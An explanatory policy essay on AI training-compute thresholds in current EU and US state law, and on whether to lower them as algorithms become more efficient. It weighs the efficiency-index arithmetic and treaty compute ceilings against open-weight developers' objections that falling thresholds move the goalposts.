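# Algorithmic efficiency gains as a reason to lower AI compute thresholds

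## What compute thresholds are and why better algorithms weaken them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or prohibition applies to an AI model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one at 10^26. Developers whose models exceed the threshold must, depending on the law, publish safety plans, test for dangerous capabilities, report accidents or pay for audits. Other developers have few or none of these duties.

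Training methods keep improving, so developers need less computation each year to match an existing capability. A compute threshold fixed in a statute stays the same, so some people who work on AI safety want legislators to lower it over time. Many defenders of open-source AI object that a threshold that can be lowered will end up covering models they understood the law would not cover.

### Counting the operations

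Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. Nearly all of them are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Because training compute is a total rather than a speed, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens it to the distance a car has traveled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI data centers have used, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations when it runs at its full rated speed for a week.

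Anyone without a developer's chip records can fall back on a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Six times 4 × 10^11 times 1.5 × 10^13 comes to 3.6 × 10^25, which is well over the European line and a little over a third of the way to the American one. On A100s that is about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 19,000 chips for ten weeks, and longer in practice because large clusters never run at their rated speed. (Many large models now use only some of their parameters on each token. For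 those, only the active parameters go into the formula.)

The formula covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower data and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would exclude this later training from the legal count. When they wrote, it usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Legislators have included it. The EU Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data. The California definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the statute, counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) uses the same wording. The legislators'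 choice probably fits current training better, since some developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than anyone did in 2024.

### Why legislators chose compute

Safety laws are meant to limit danger, but nobody can measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet. A developer can, however, calculate the compute a training run will use before it starts, while a test of capabilities needs a model that is at least partly trained. Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the total without learning trade secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold automatically exempts university groups and small companies.

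Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is linked to capability. The link comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an "even cruder proxy" for risk. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models to decide which precautions they need.

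They write that compute tracks capability for a given model architecture and training algorithm. This condition matters because the same number of operations yields a different level of capability when the algorithm changes.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the 10^26 figure into American policy in October 2023. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had reached it at the time, and sees no strong technical basis for the number. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order, but state legislators kept the figure. The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and treats it as a presumption that a developer can try to rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

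Sources disagree on some details of the state laws. New York's act no longer has a minimum compute cost, because the amendments of March 2026 removed it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the act as covering only models with more than $100 million in compute costs, which was true of an earlier version. The dates below come from Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) for California, the Senate's text for New York, and Levi and colleagues for Illinois. The EU enforcement date comes from Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

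| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Notice to the government of training plans; reports on the security of the model's parameters; results of adversarial safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission; model evaluations; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity | In force; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
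| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency report with each release; incident reports within 15 days. Developers with over $500 million in revenue also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must register with the state | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
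| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

New York has already opened registration, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state laws may not last in this form, because a draft bill from one Democrat and one Republican in the House would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's June report, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

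A threshold of 10^25 covers many more models than one of 10^26. As of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen were between the two thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The counts are based on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The EU also has a lower tier at 10^23, where developers must keep technical documentation and a copyright policy.

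### Reporting, safety duties and ceilings

How much a lower line would cost developers depends on what happens to them when they cross it.

The 2023 order was mainly a reporting rule. Developers above the compute threshold had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the resulting model, and what their tests had found. If legislators lower such a threshold and it then covers a harmless model, the developer files unnecessary reports, and the agency that has to read them may bear the heavier burden.

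Safety duties cost more, because a developer needs specialists to evaluate a model for help with bioweapons, write and follow a risk framework, or undergo an audit, and a smaller firm pays nearly as much for this work as a larger one. In Illinois, a large developer that fails in these duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The American statutes reduce the burden on smaller companies with a revenue test. A company that crosses the 10^26 threshold with less than $500 million in yearly revenue still has to publish a transparency report, report incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a framework or an auditor. If a state lowered the threshold and kept the revenue test, most small developers would therefore take on fairly light duties. The EU's upper tier has no revenue test,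 so lowering its threshold would impose the full set of duties on every developer it newly covered.

A ceiling bans all training above a compute threshold. None of the five laws in the table contains one, though some proposals for international agreements on AI do. Lowering a ceiling from 10^26 to a third of that makes a planned model at 5 × 10^25 illegal. A mistake would also be hard to correct. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone as long as regulators can lift them once a model turns out to be harmless, but under a ceiling nobody may train the model to find out. Yet failing to lower the threshold also does the most damage when it is a ceiling. If the aim is to prevent a certain capability from existing, a fixed ceiling only delays it as methods improve. A missed report is a smaller loss, and regulators can often get the information later.

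People arguing about "lowering the threshold" often don't say which of these uses they mean. Someone can reasonably support lowering the threshold for reports over time but oppose doing so for audits.

### Open-weight models

Developers release AI models in two main ways. Most of the best-known models run on their developer's servers, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, block a customer, fix a fault quickly or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters (the "weights"), and anyone can download, run and modify them. DeepSeek's R1, from China, is a well-known example. Researchers and small companies value these models because they can study and adapt them without asking permission or paying for each use. But the developer cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them, or stop users from removing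 the safeguards through further training.

This is why scope matters much more to open developers. A company can pay to monitor users of a model it hosts, but it can't monitor people who run its published weights on their own machines. The best-known example of a duty that raises this problem was in California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. If a shutdown duty covers copies already on other people's machines, a developer can comply only by never releasing the weights, so the duty amounts to a ban on releasing open models above the compute threshold, whatever its drafters intended.

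The laws now in force are much milder. CSIS found no shutdown duty in any of the newer state bills it compared. SB 53 counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deploying it, so a developer that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations owes the same transparency report as any other developer. The duty to secure weights against theft covers only unreleased ones. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it. A developer that cannot see how people use its model will discover incidents late or never, but the statute does not punish ignorance as such. An open-weight developer can comply with all of these requirements. The European duty to mitigate systemic risks is harder to judge, because many mitigations are safeguards that someone who downloads the model can remove.

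So the fear of a ban is mostly that legislators might later attach heavier duties to the threshold, once it has been lowered to cover open models. The same facts can also support the opposite worry. If nobody can recall a model after release, it needs to be checked beforehand, and a threshold that has become too high lets developers release it unchecked.

### How a fixed line erodes

Suppose that a capability worth regulating, such as competent help with a cyberattack, takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. Call this yearly divisor the efficiency factor, g, so that here g = 3. After t years the capability needs 10^26 / g^t operations:

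| Years from now | Operations needed | Over the 10^26 line? | Over the 10^25 line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | At the line | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

Within a year, a developer can build an equally capable and equally dangerous model with too little compute to trigger any obligations under the American laws. After three years, the developer can also stay below the compute threshold for the EU's presumption. To keep a threshold at the same level of capability, a legislature would have to divide it by three every year.

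A run of just under 10^26 operations next year will produce what would take 3 × 10^26 today. People in the field call the second figure effective compute, meaning the operations actually used multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting date. A fixed threshold on actual operations therefore allows more effective compute as algorithms improve. More developers will also be able to build a given model, even if chips get no cheaper. The capability that 10^26 operations produce today takes about 530,000 A100 chip-weeks now and will take about 177,000 in a year.

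The factor of three is illustrative, and estimates of the real rate vary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that equates progress in language-model algorithms with doubling the training budget every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Heim and Koessler treat this progress as a gradual drift of the whole field and distinguish it from evasion, in which a particular developer deliberately stays under the threshold.

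Maldonado describes two other ways that capable models can stay below a compute threshold. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. The other is reasoning models, which do much of their computation while answering a question, when it no longer counts as training compute. Distillation differs from an ordinary efficiency gain in a way that matters for regulation, because someone must first have trained the stronger model, probably above the threshold.

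A fixed threshold can cover more models each year even as algorithms improve, because developers have also increased the compute in their largest training runs, about fourfold a year since 2010 by Heim and Koessler's figures. Maldonado quotes Epoch AI projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But a threshold of 10^26 can still miss models with a capability it used to cover, because better algorithms let developers reach that capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler conclude that the direction in which a threshold should move "is not obvious", and they list reasons both to raise it and to lower it.

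Whether a legislature or agency that lowers a compute threshold because algorithms have improved is maintaining its existing rule or making a new one depends on the threshold's purpose. If legislators chose 10^26 operations as a proxy for a level of capability, lowering the number as algorithms improve keeps the rule applied to that level. If they meant to single out a small group of very large developers, the same change brings in developers the rule was written to leave out. California's legislature gave some support to each reading in the opening findings of SB 53. It set out to follow the frontier of AI while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also accepted that models from those companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

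## The case for lowering the threshold as algorithms improve

The case for lowering a compute threshold assumes that legislators chose the threshold to mark a level of danger. Danger depends on what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. As algorithms improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold loosens the rule even though no legislator voted to loosen it. Keeping the rule as strict as it was requires lowering the threshold.

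Most of the case for lowering thresholds is fairly uncontroversial. Heim and Koessler, who also see reasons to raise thresholds, agree that lowering one at the pace of algorithmic progress would keep it tied to the same level of capability. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds when technological developments, such as "algorithmic improvements", make that necessary. But the Act doesn't specify whether to raise or lower them. The thresholds are meant to "reflect the state of the art", which could also justify raising them as developers spend more on training.

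The resources needed to reach a given capability can fall sharply in a few years. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* gives the example of training a program to sort photographs into categories. Reaching 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips, which don't change how many operations training takes and so aren't a reason to lower a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters of the EU AI Act confused cheaper hardware with better algorithms when they listed "increased hardware efficiency" as another reason to amend the thresholds.

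### The efficiency index

An efficiency index is a rule that lowers a compute threshold at the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Call the original threshold T0 and the date from which the index counts, the base date, t0. If a model with the worrying capability takes exactly T0 operations to train on that date, legislators have to divide the threshold by the efficiency factor, g, every year to keep it at the same capability:

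T(t) = T0 / g^(t − t0)

Here t is the current date, in years. A training run of C operations exceeds the threshold when C > T(t), or equivalently when C × g^(t − t0) > T0. The quantity C × g^(t − t0) is the run's effective compute, so a falling threshold on actual operations is a fixed threshold on effective compute.

The index takes log(T0 / L) / log(g) years to fall to a lower level L. At g = 3, falling from 10^26 to 10^25 takes 1 / 0.477, or about 2.1 years. Estimates of g differ, so the table gives three values.

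| Efficiency factor g | Threshold after one year | Years to reach 10^25 | Years to reach 10^24 | Years to reach 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The first drop, to 10^25, would lower the American states' thresholds to match the EU's upper tier, and Anthropic has proposed the same tenfold cut to the US threshold. At 10^23, the states would impose safety duties on models for which the EU requires only documentation and a copyright policy. Even on the slowest of these assumptions, the threshold would reach 10^23 in little more than six years.

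The base date matters nearly as much as g. At g = 3, an index that starts in October 2023, when President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure, would put the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24 in December 2026. If it starts in January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect, the threshold would be 3.6 × 10^25, eleven times higher. Legislators who adopt an index have to decide whether it should make up for progress that has already happened. The formula also preserves whatever relation between compute and danger held on the base date, so if the 10^26 figure was a guess, every later threshold is based on that guess. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations in October 2023, so nobody could have tested what such a model was able to do.

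A threshold can fall automatically, or a regulator can review it periodically. Heim and Koessler describe both approaches, and note that the 2023 order and the EU Act each set a fixed number and told an official body to update it. If a legislature reconsiders its threshold only every three years, the threshold will be 27 times too high just before each review at g = 3, and 216 times too high at g = 6. Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months, since at g = 3 algorithms improve by about 20 percent in two months. Heim and Koessler would also let regulators override an automatic rule, because officials may learn things about risk that no formula includes.

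### The comparison with inflation

Legislators often adjust money thresholds for inflation, and an efficiency index would adjust compute thresholds in a similar way. California's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If prices rise 3 percent a year and that figure doesn't change, in ten years it will cover companies with revenue above about $372 million in today's money. Raising the figure with prices would keep the same sort of company in scope, and few people would call that a new law. Supporters of an index can make the same argument for lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improve, since this would keep the same capabilities in scope.

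But inflation is much slower than algorithmic progress. At 3 percent a year, prices take 78 years to rise tenfold, while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold in about two years if efficiency triples each year (g = 3). Errors in the estimated rate also compound faster. Misjudging inflation by one percentage point puts a money threshold off by about 10 percent after a decade, while a regulator who believes g is 3 when it is really 6 will set the compute threshold eight times too high after only three years.

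Statisticians measure price changes by tracking the cost of an agreed basket of goods. AI researchers have no agreed basket of capabilities for measuring efficiency gains, and the result depends on which capabilities they include. Test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, is easy to measure but gives little indication of whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. Tests of practical abilities are more relevant, but scores vary with how the tester prompts the model and how much fine-tuning it has had. Heim and Koessler imagine that "a nominal basket of benchmarks" might one day make effective compute as standard a measure as GDP per capita, but for now they advise regulators not to use it. Indexing a threshold to algorithmic efficiency amounts to setting it in effective compute, so their advice counts against writing such an index into law today.

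The comparison also fails because inflation changes the value of everyone's dollars at once, while algorithmic progress is uneven. Some developers have methods that nobody else knows about, and others are a year or two behind. A threshold that falls at the average rate of progress can start to cover a developer still using last year's methods, even though its models are no more capable than before. It can also miss a developer whose methods are well ahead of the average, because that developer can train a model above the intended capability using less compute than the threshold.

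### Who has proposed a falling threshold

The best-known early call to lower a compute limit as algorithms improve came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In March 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in Time magazine, in *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (also published as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*), that the halt should be worldwide and indefinite. The article called for a ceiling on the compute anyone, including militaries, may use in training. The ceiling would come down over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Yudkowsky did not give a starting number or a rate, or say who would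 make the changes. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ceiling in a draft treaty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, has since proposed specific limits as part of a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American states' threshold. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors before starting, and monitors would follow the run. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 operations of further training. At least two well-known open-weight models from 2025 are above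 the 10^24 limit, DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives algorithmic progress as one reason for setting the training ceiling as low as 10^24 operations. It assumes that the agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, or faster recently. At the threefold rate, 10^24 operations would by then achieve what took between 3 and 9 × 10^24 at the time of writing. The training compute of both R1 and gpt-oss-120B falls in that range, so developers could legally train new models about as good as those two on the day the ceiling took effect, even though it looks far below the models of 2025. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need,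 and that any such figure is a gamble.

The draft contains no formula for lowering the ceiling afterwards. A technical body would test models trained under the agreement to learn what a given amount of compute can now produce, and would propose new thresholds based on the results. If waiting would be a security risk, the body's director could change a threshold at once. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto approval. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of fifteen that could approve a change by majority vote. Giving two rival governments a veto may be necessary to get them to sign, but it means either could bring back the old, higher ceiling by withholding consent. Under an automatic index,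 the ceiling would keep falling unless both agreed to stop it.

A regulator could also attach an index to a reporting rule that bans nothing. One version would adjust the threshold for the efficiency of each developer's methods. The regulator would estimate how much compute a standard method needs to reach a worrying capability, say 10^26 operations. A developer using that method would report at 10^26, and one whose method needs only a third as much would report at 3.3 × 10^25. This would address the unevenness that a general index ignores, but it would be hard to run, and harder to enforce than a single number that everyone can check. The regulator would have to predict what models can do at various amounts of compute, revise the baseline whenever better methods became standard, and find out how efficient each company's secret methods are. Companies could dispute each added calculation.

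### Why a ceiling needs the index most

Reporting rules can achieve much of their purpose without an index. A government that wants early warning mainly needs to hear about the most powerful current models, because nobody has seen their abilities before. As long as the largest training runs keep growing, these models will usually be above a fixed threshold. The government won't hear about cheaper models that match last year's best, which is a real loss, but it has already seen what last year's best could do.

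Under a compute ceiling, the most capable legal models are those trained with just under the limit, and they become more capable as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a fixed ceiling of 10^24 operations will after five years permit models that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations at the start, more than twice the amount at which American states now impose safety duties. Yudkowsky and MIRI want a ban because they believe that a sufficiently capable model could kill everyone, and they want the ceiling to fall for the same reason.

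### Limits on chips and research

Lowering the ceiling achieves little if inspectors cannot detect the runs it forbids. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, these chips would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10^24 operations, which is long enough to make cheating impractical. The table shows how that time would change if algorithms keep improving at g = 3 and the ceiling falls to match.

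| Years after the start | Ceiling | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 |

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. By the fourth year, then, a good home computer could break the rule by running for two years. Scher and colleagues write that the largest cluster a government can safely leave unmonitored would shrink to a third of its size each year, until ordinary computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

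So the draft limits hardware by requiring larger clusters to move into declared facilities, having inspectors track new chips from the factory onward, and letting the Executive Council cap yearly production. Chip controls make a falling ceiling enforceable for longer because they leave fewer chips for a secret project. They cannot do so indefinitely while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips such a project needs.

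This is why the draft would also restrict research that dramatically reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI, along with work on better AI chips and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. Developers of monitored models could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady threefold decline in compute needed. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An index based on measured progress would adjust to the next such jump only after someone had used it. They also fear that an entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute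 that no threshold of this kind would help.

The research limits aim to bring g in the formula down to 1. If they succeeded completely, T(t) would stay at T0 and nobody would need to lower the ceiling. The power to lower it is meant for progress that happens despite the ban. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought that a superintelligence might need only 10^20 operations, or 27 hours on a single H100, and argued that governments should not build a plan around enforcing such a limit. If the reader is right about the number, a compute ceiling would fail no matter how quickly governments lowered it.

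Some recent proposals for slowing AI don't use a falling threshold. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring AI companies to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety work whose code and results they publish. Only 5 percent would be left for everything else, including private research on better algorithms. This would probably reduce g without making any line of research illegal. The government would measure capabilities directly and adjust the percentages.

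### Whether equal capability means equal danger

The index holds capability constant, but legislators care about danger, which can change even when capability doesn't. For example, attackers may do great damage in the first months with a new model that can find security flaws in widely used software. If software companies use the same model to find and repair those flaws, an equally capable model two years later is less of a threat. Heim and Koessler also mention changes in how many people want to misuse AI and in how well institutions cope with attacks and accidents. They conclude that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall.

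The formula can take this into account. Let h be the factor by which the effective compute that society can safely tolerate grows each year. The threshold should then follow

T(t) = T0 × (h / g)^(t − t0)

If society never gets better at coping, h is 1 and this is the plain efficiency index. If h equals g, the threshold should stay where it is. Someone who accepts that g is 3 and defends a fixed threshold as a constant level of protection must therefore believe that society can safely handle three times as much effective compute each year as the year before. That may be true of some dangers, but it needs evidence just as much as the claim that society isn't adapting at all.

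Heim and Koessler's "upper limit" is also a little too strong. If the number of malicious users grows, or if AI helps attackers more than defenders, a given capability becomes more dangerous over time. Then h is below 1, and the threshold should fall faster than algorithms improve.

How much this matters depends on the danger a rule is meant to prevent. Defenders can patch software in weeks, so the assumption of constant danger is weakest for cyberattacks. It is stronger for biological weapons, which Scher and colleagues think may be too difficult to defend against. They don't expect society to adapt to a misaligned superintelligence at all, because nobody would be in a position to learn from the first failure. If they are right, h stays at 1 for that danger, at least until researchers learn how to build superintelligence safely.

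## The case that a falling threshold moves the goalposts

People who defend open-source AI can accept an efficiency index's arithmetic and still object that nobody consented to the lower thresholds it produces. When legislators propose a compute threshold, its supporters say the law will reach only a few giant training runs, so people who build or use smaller models have little reason to fight it. An index then lowers the threshold every year without another vote. Each cut looks like routine maintenance, so hardly anyone campaigns against it. After enough cuts, the law covers training runs that its supporters once described as harmless. If it also imposes duties that an open-weight developer can't meet, it becomes a ban on open models that people thought they could keep.

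A falling threshold could eventually reach the amount of compute used to train Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the American states' threshold. If California had indexed SB 53's threshold when the law took effect in January 2026, the threshold would fall to Llama 2's level in spring 2030 at g = 3.

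Supporters of an index have a good answer to this example. If regulators had measured g correctly, a new model trained with that much compute in 2030 would be about as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2026. Llama 2 itself would be no more capable than when Meta released it, and a law that applied only to new models wouldn't cover it. Indexing would keep the threshold at the same level of capability, which a fixed threshold wouldn't do.

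That answer works if people agreed to a level of capability. But supporters of compute thresholds have often promised that the law would leave nearly all developers alone.

### The promise in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's SB 1047, wrote in an open letter that almost all developers of open models "will face literally no requirements at all". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) that this would be true only until open models reached the threshold. His argument was based on how easily people can change a model after its release. Someone had fine-tuned Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model, for about 0.03 percent of its original training time, and the new version contradicted the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan and the Uyghurs that the original had repeated.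 Nobody can guarantee what thousands of such modified copies will do, so a developer who must show that a model is safe before releasing its weights can't release them. Howard concluded that only closed commercial models would remain above the threshold. He wanted the law to regulate the deployment of AI systems rather than the release of weights.

Howard was writing about a threshold that open developers would reach by training larger models. An index would make them reach it sooner. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations, one twenty-fifth of 10^26. A developer who starts at that level and uses four times as much compute each year, roughly the growth rate of the largest training runs, would reach a fixed threshold of 10^26 in 2.3 years, or in 1.3 years if the threshold also fell threefold each year.

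Other critics of SB 1047 focused on its penalties. Pirate Wires' *The forces behind Scott Wiener's steadfast defense of SB 1047* (2024) predicted the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI", because developers would be liable for crimes that other people committed with their models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng complained in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the requirements were ambiguous and unreasonable. Both objections are to the bill's duties, and California and New York later passed laws with lighter duties that an open-weight developer can meet. The goalpost argument against laws like these therefore depends on predicting that legislators will add heavier duties later.

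### Proposals that covered models already in use

Open-source advocates have some reason to make that prediction. In January 2024 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published a survey of safety organizations' proposals, which the AI newsletter Ben's Bites (2024) carried. 1a3orn was responding to claims that these organizations wanted to restrict only a handful of future models and that nobody had tried to ban existing open ones. 1a3orn found several proposals that would have covered Llama 2, which thousands of people were already using. Some of them relied on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as well as on compute.

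| Organization | A model is covered if it has | What the proposal would require |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10^23 operations, 80 billion parameters or 70 percent on MMLU | Several duties that, according to 1a3orn, would effectively ban open release |
| The Future Society | 10^23 to 10^26 operations, or 68 to 88 percent on MMLU | Continuous monitoring, and the ability to withdraw a model after release |
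| PauseAI | About 1 billion parameters | Approval before training |
| A StopAI group advised by the company Conjecture | 10^23 operations | No training at all |

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed rules to a US government agency and said they would "only regulate a small fraction of the overall AI development ecosystem". It also wrote that the 10^23 figure "would be updated over time in order to account for algorithmic improvements", and 1a3orn added a note that this meant downward. If the government had adopted the rule in mid-2023 and lowered the threshold at g = 3, the threshold would now be about 2 × 10^21 operations. The sixteen H100 chips that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored could perform that many operations in a day and a half.

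1a3orn is a critic of these organizations, but calls the list partial and acknowledges that other people in AI safety don't want such bans. In some cases, 1a3orn inferred that a proposal amounted to a ban. For example, The Future Society, a think tank, asked that developers be able to withdraw their models, which would ban open weights whether or not the think tank intended that.

The initial threshold in each of these proposals was low enough to cover Llama 2. None of the proposals started with a high threshold, won support and then lowered it. The survey is therefore good evidence that some safety organizations wanted to restrict the open models available at the time, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a threshold that starts at 10^26.

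### The Center for AI Policy's first draft

A lobbying group's first proposal shows how quickly such a number can change. The Center for AI Policy (2023), a Washington organization separate from the Center for AI Safety, introduced itself on the forum LessWrong by proposing a federal authority to license frontier AI. Its draft definition covered any model that scored above 70 percent on MMLU or was trained on a trillion tokens, among other criteria. The Center said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

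Commenters pointed out that nearly every language model from the previous six months, including Llama, Falcon and Qwen, had been trained on at least a trillion tokens. The Center dropped the trillion-token criterion and promised to exempt existing open models and give clearly harmless ones a quick way to become exempt. It also reworded its claim about who would be affected to "only a few technical labs" and "people working with their models". One commenter replied that the most popular Llama 2 weights alone had over 500,000 downloads, so a very large number of people were working with those models.

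Thomas Larsen, the Center's director, explained that the MMLU criterion was just above Llama 2's score of 68.9 percent. He added that open models would probably improve before any law passed, so "we could potentially set the bar higher". In another reply, he said he expected the thresholds to be "revised significantly".

Critics thought the revisions confirmed that the number meant little, but the revisions raised it. By January 2024, according to 1a3orn, the Center was discussing a threshold of 85 percent on MMLU or 3 × 10^24 operations, and a later model bill used 10^26 operations in part of its definition. The Center changed its aim less. Its staff told commenters that they considered it dangerous to release the weights of models at the current frontier and wanted to stop open models from advancing further. The later bill would have let an administrator change the thresholds by regulation,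 and it listed algorithmic efficiency as a reason for doing so.

One commenter suggested halving the threshold every year. If 10^27 operations were dangerous with 2023 methods and algorithms became twice as efficient each year, 10^24 operations would be enough to be dangerous ten years later. The commenter also advised the Center to say openly that its proposal would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years.

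### Whether advance notice is enough

Safety advocates can fairly say they announced from the start that the threshold would fall. Yudkowsky did so in Time in 2023, and the Center for AI Safety included a falling threshold in its proposed rules. But 1a3orn complains that organizations often sent such documents to officials and legislative staff without publicizing them. An advocate's article also doesn't show what a legislature has agreed to.

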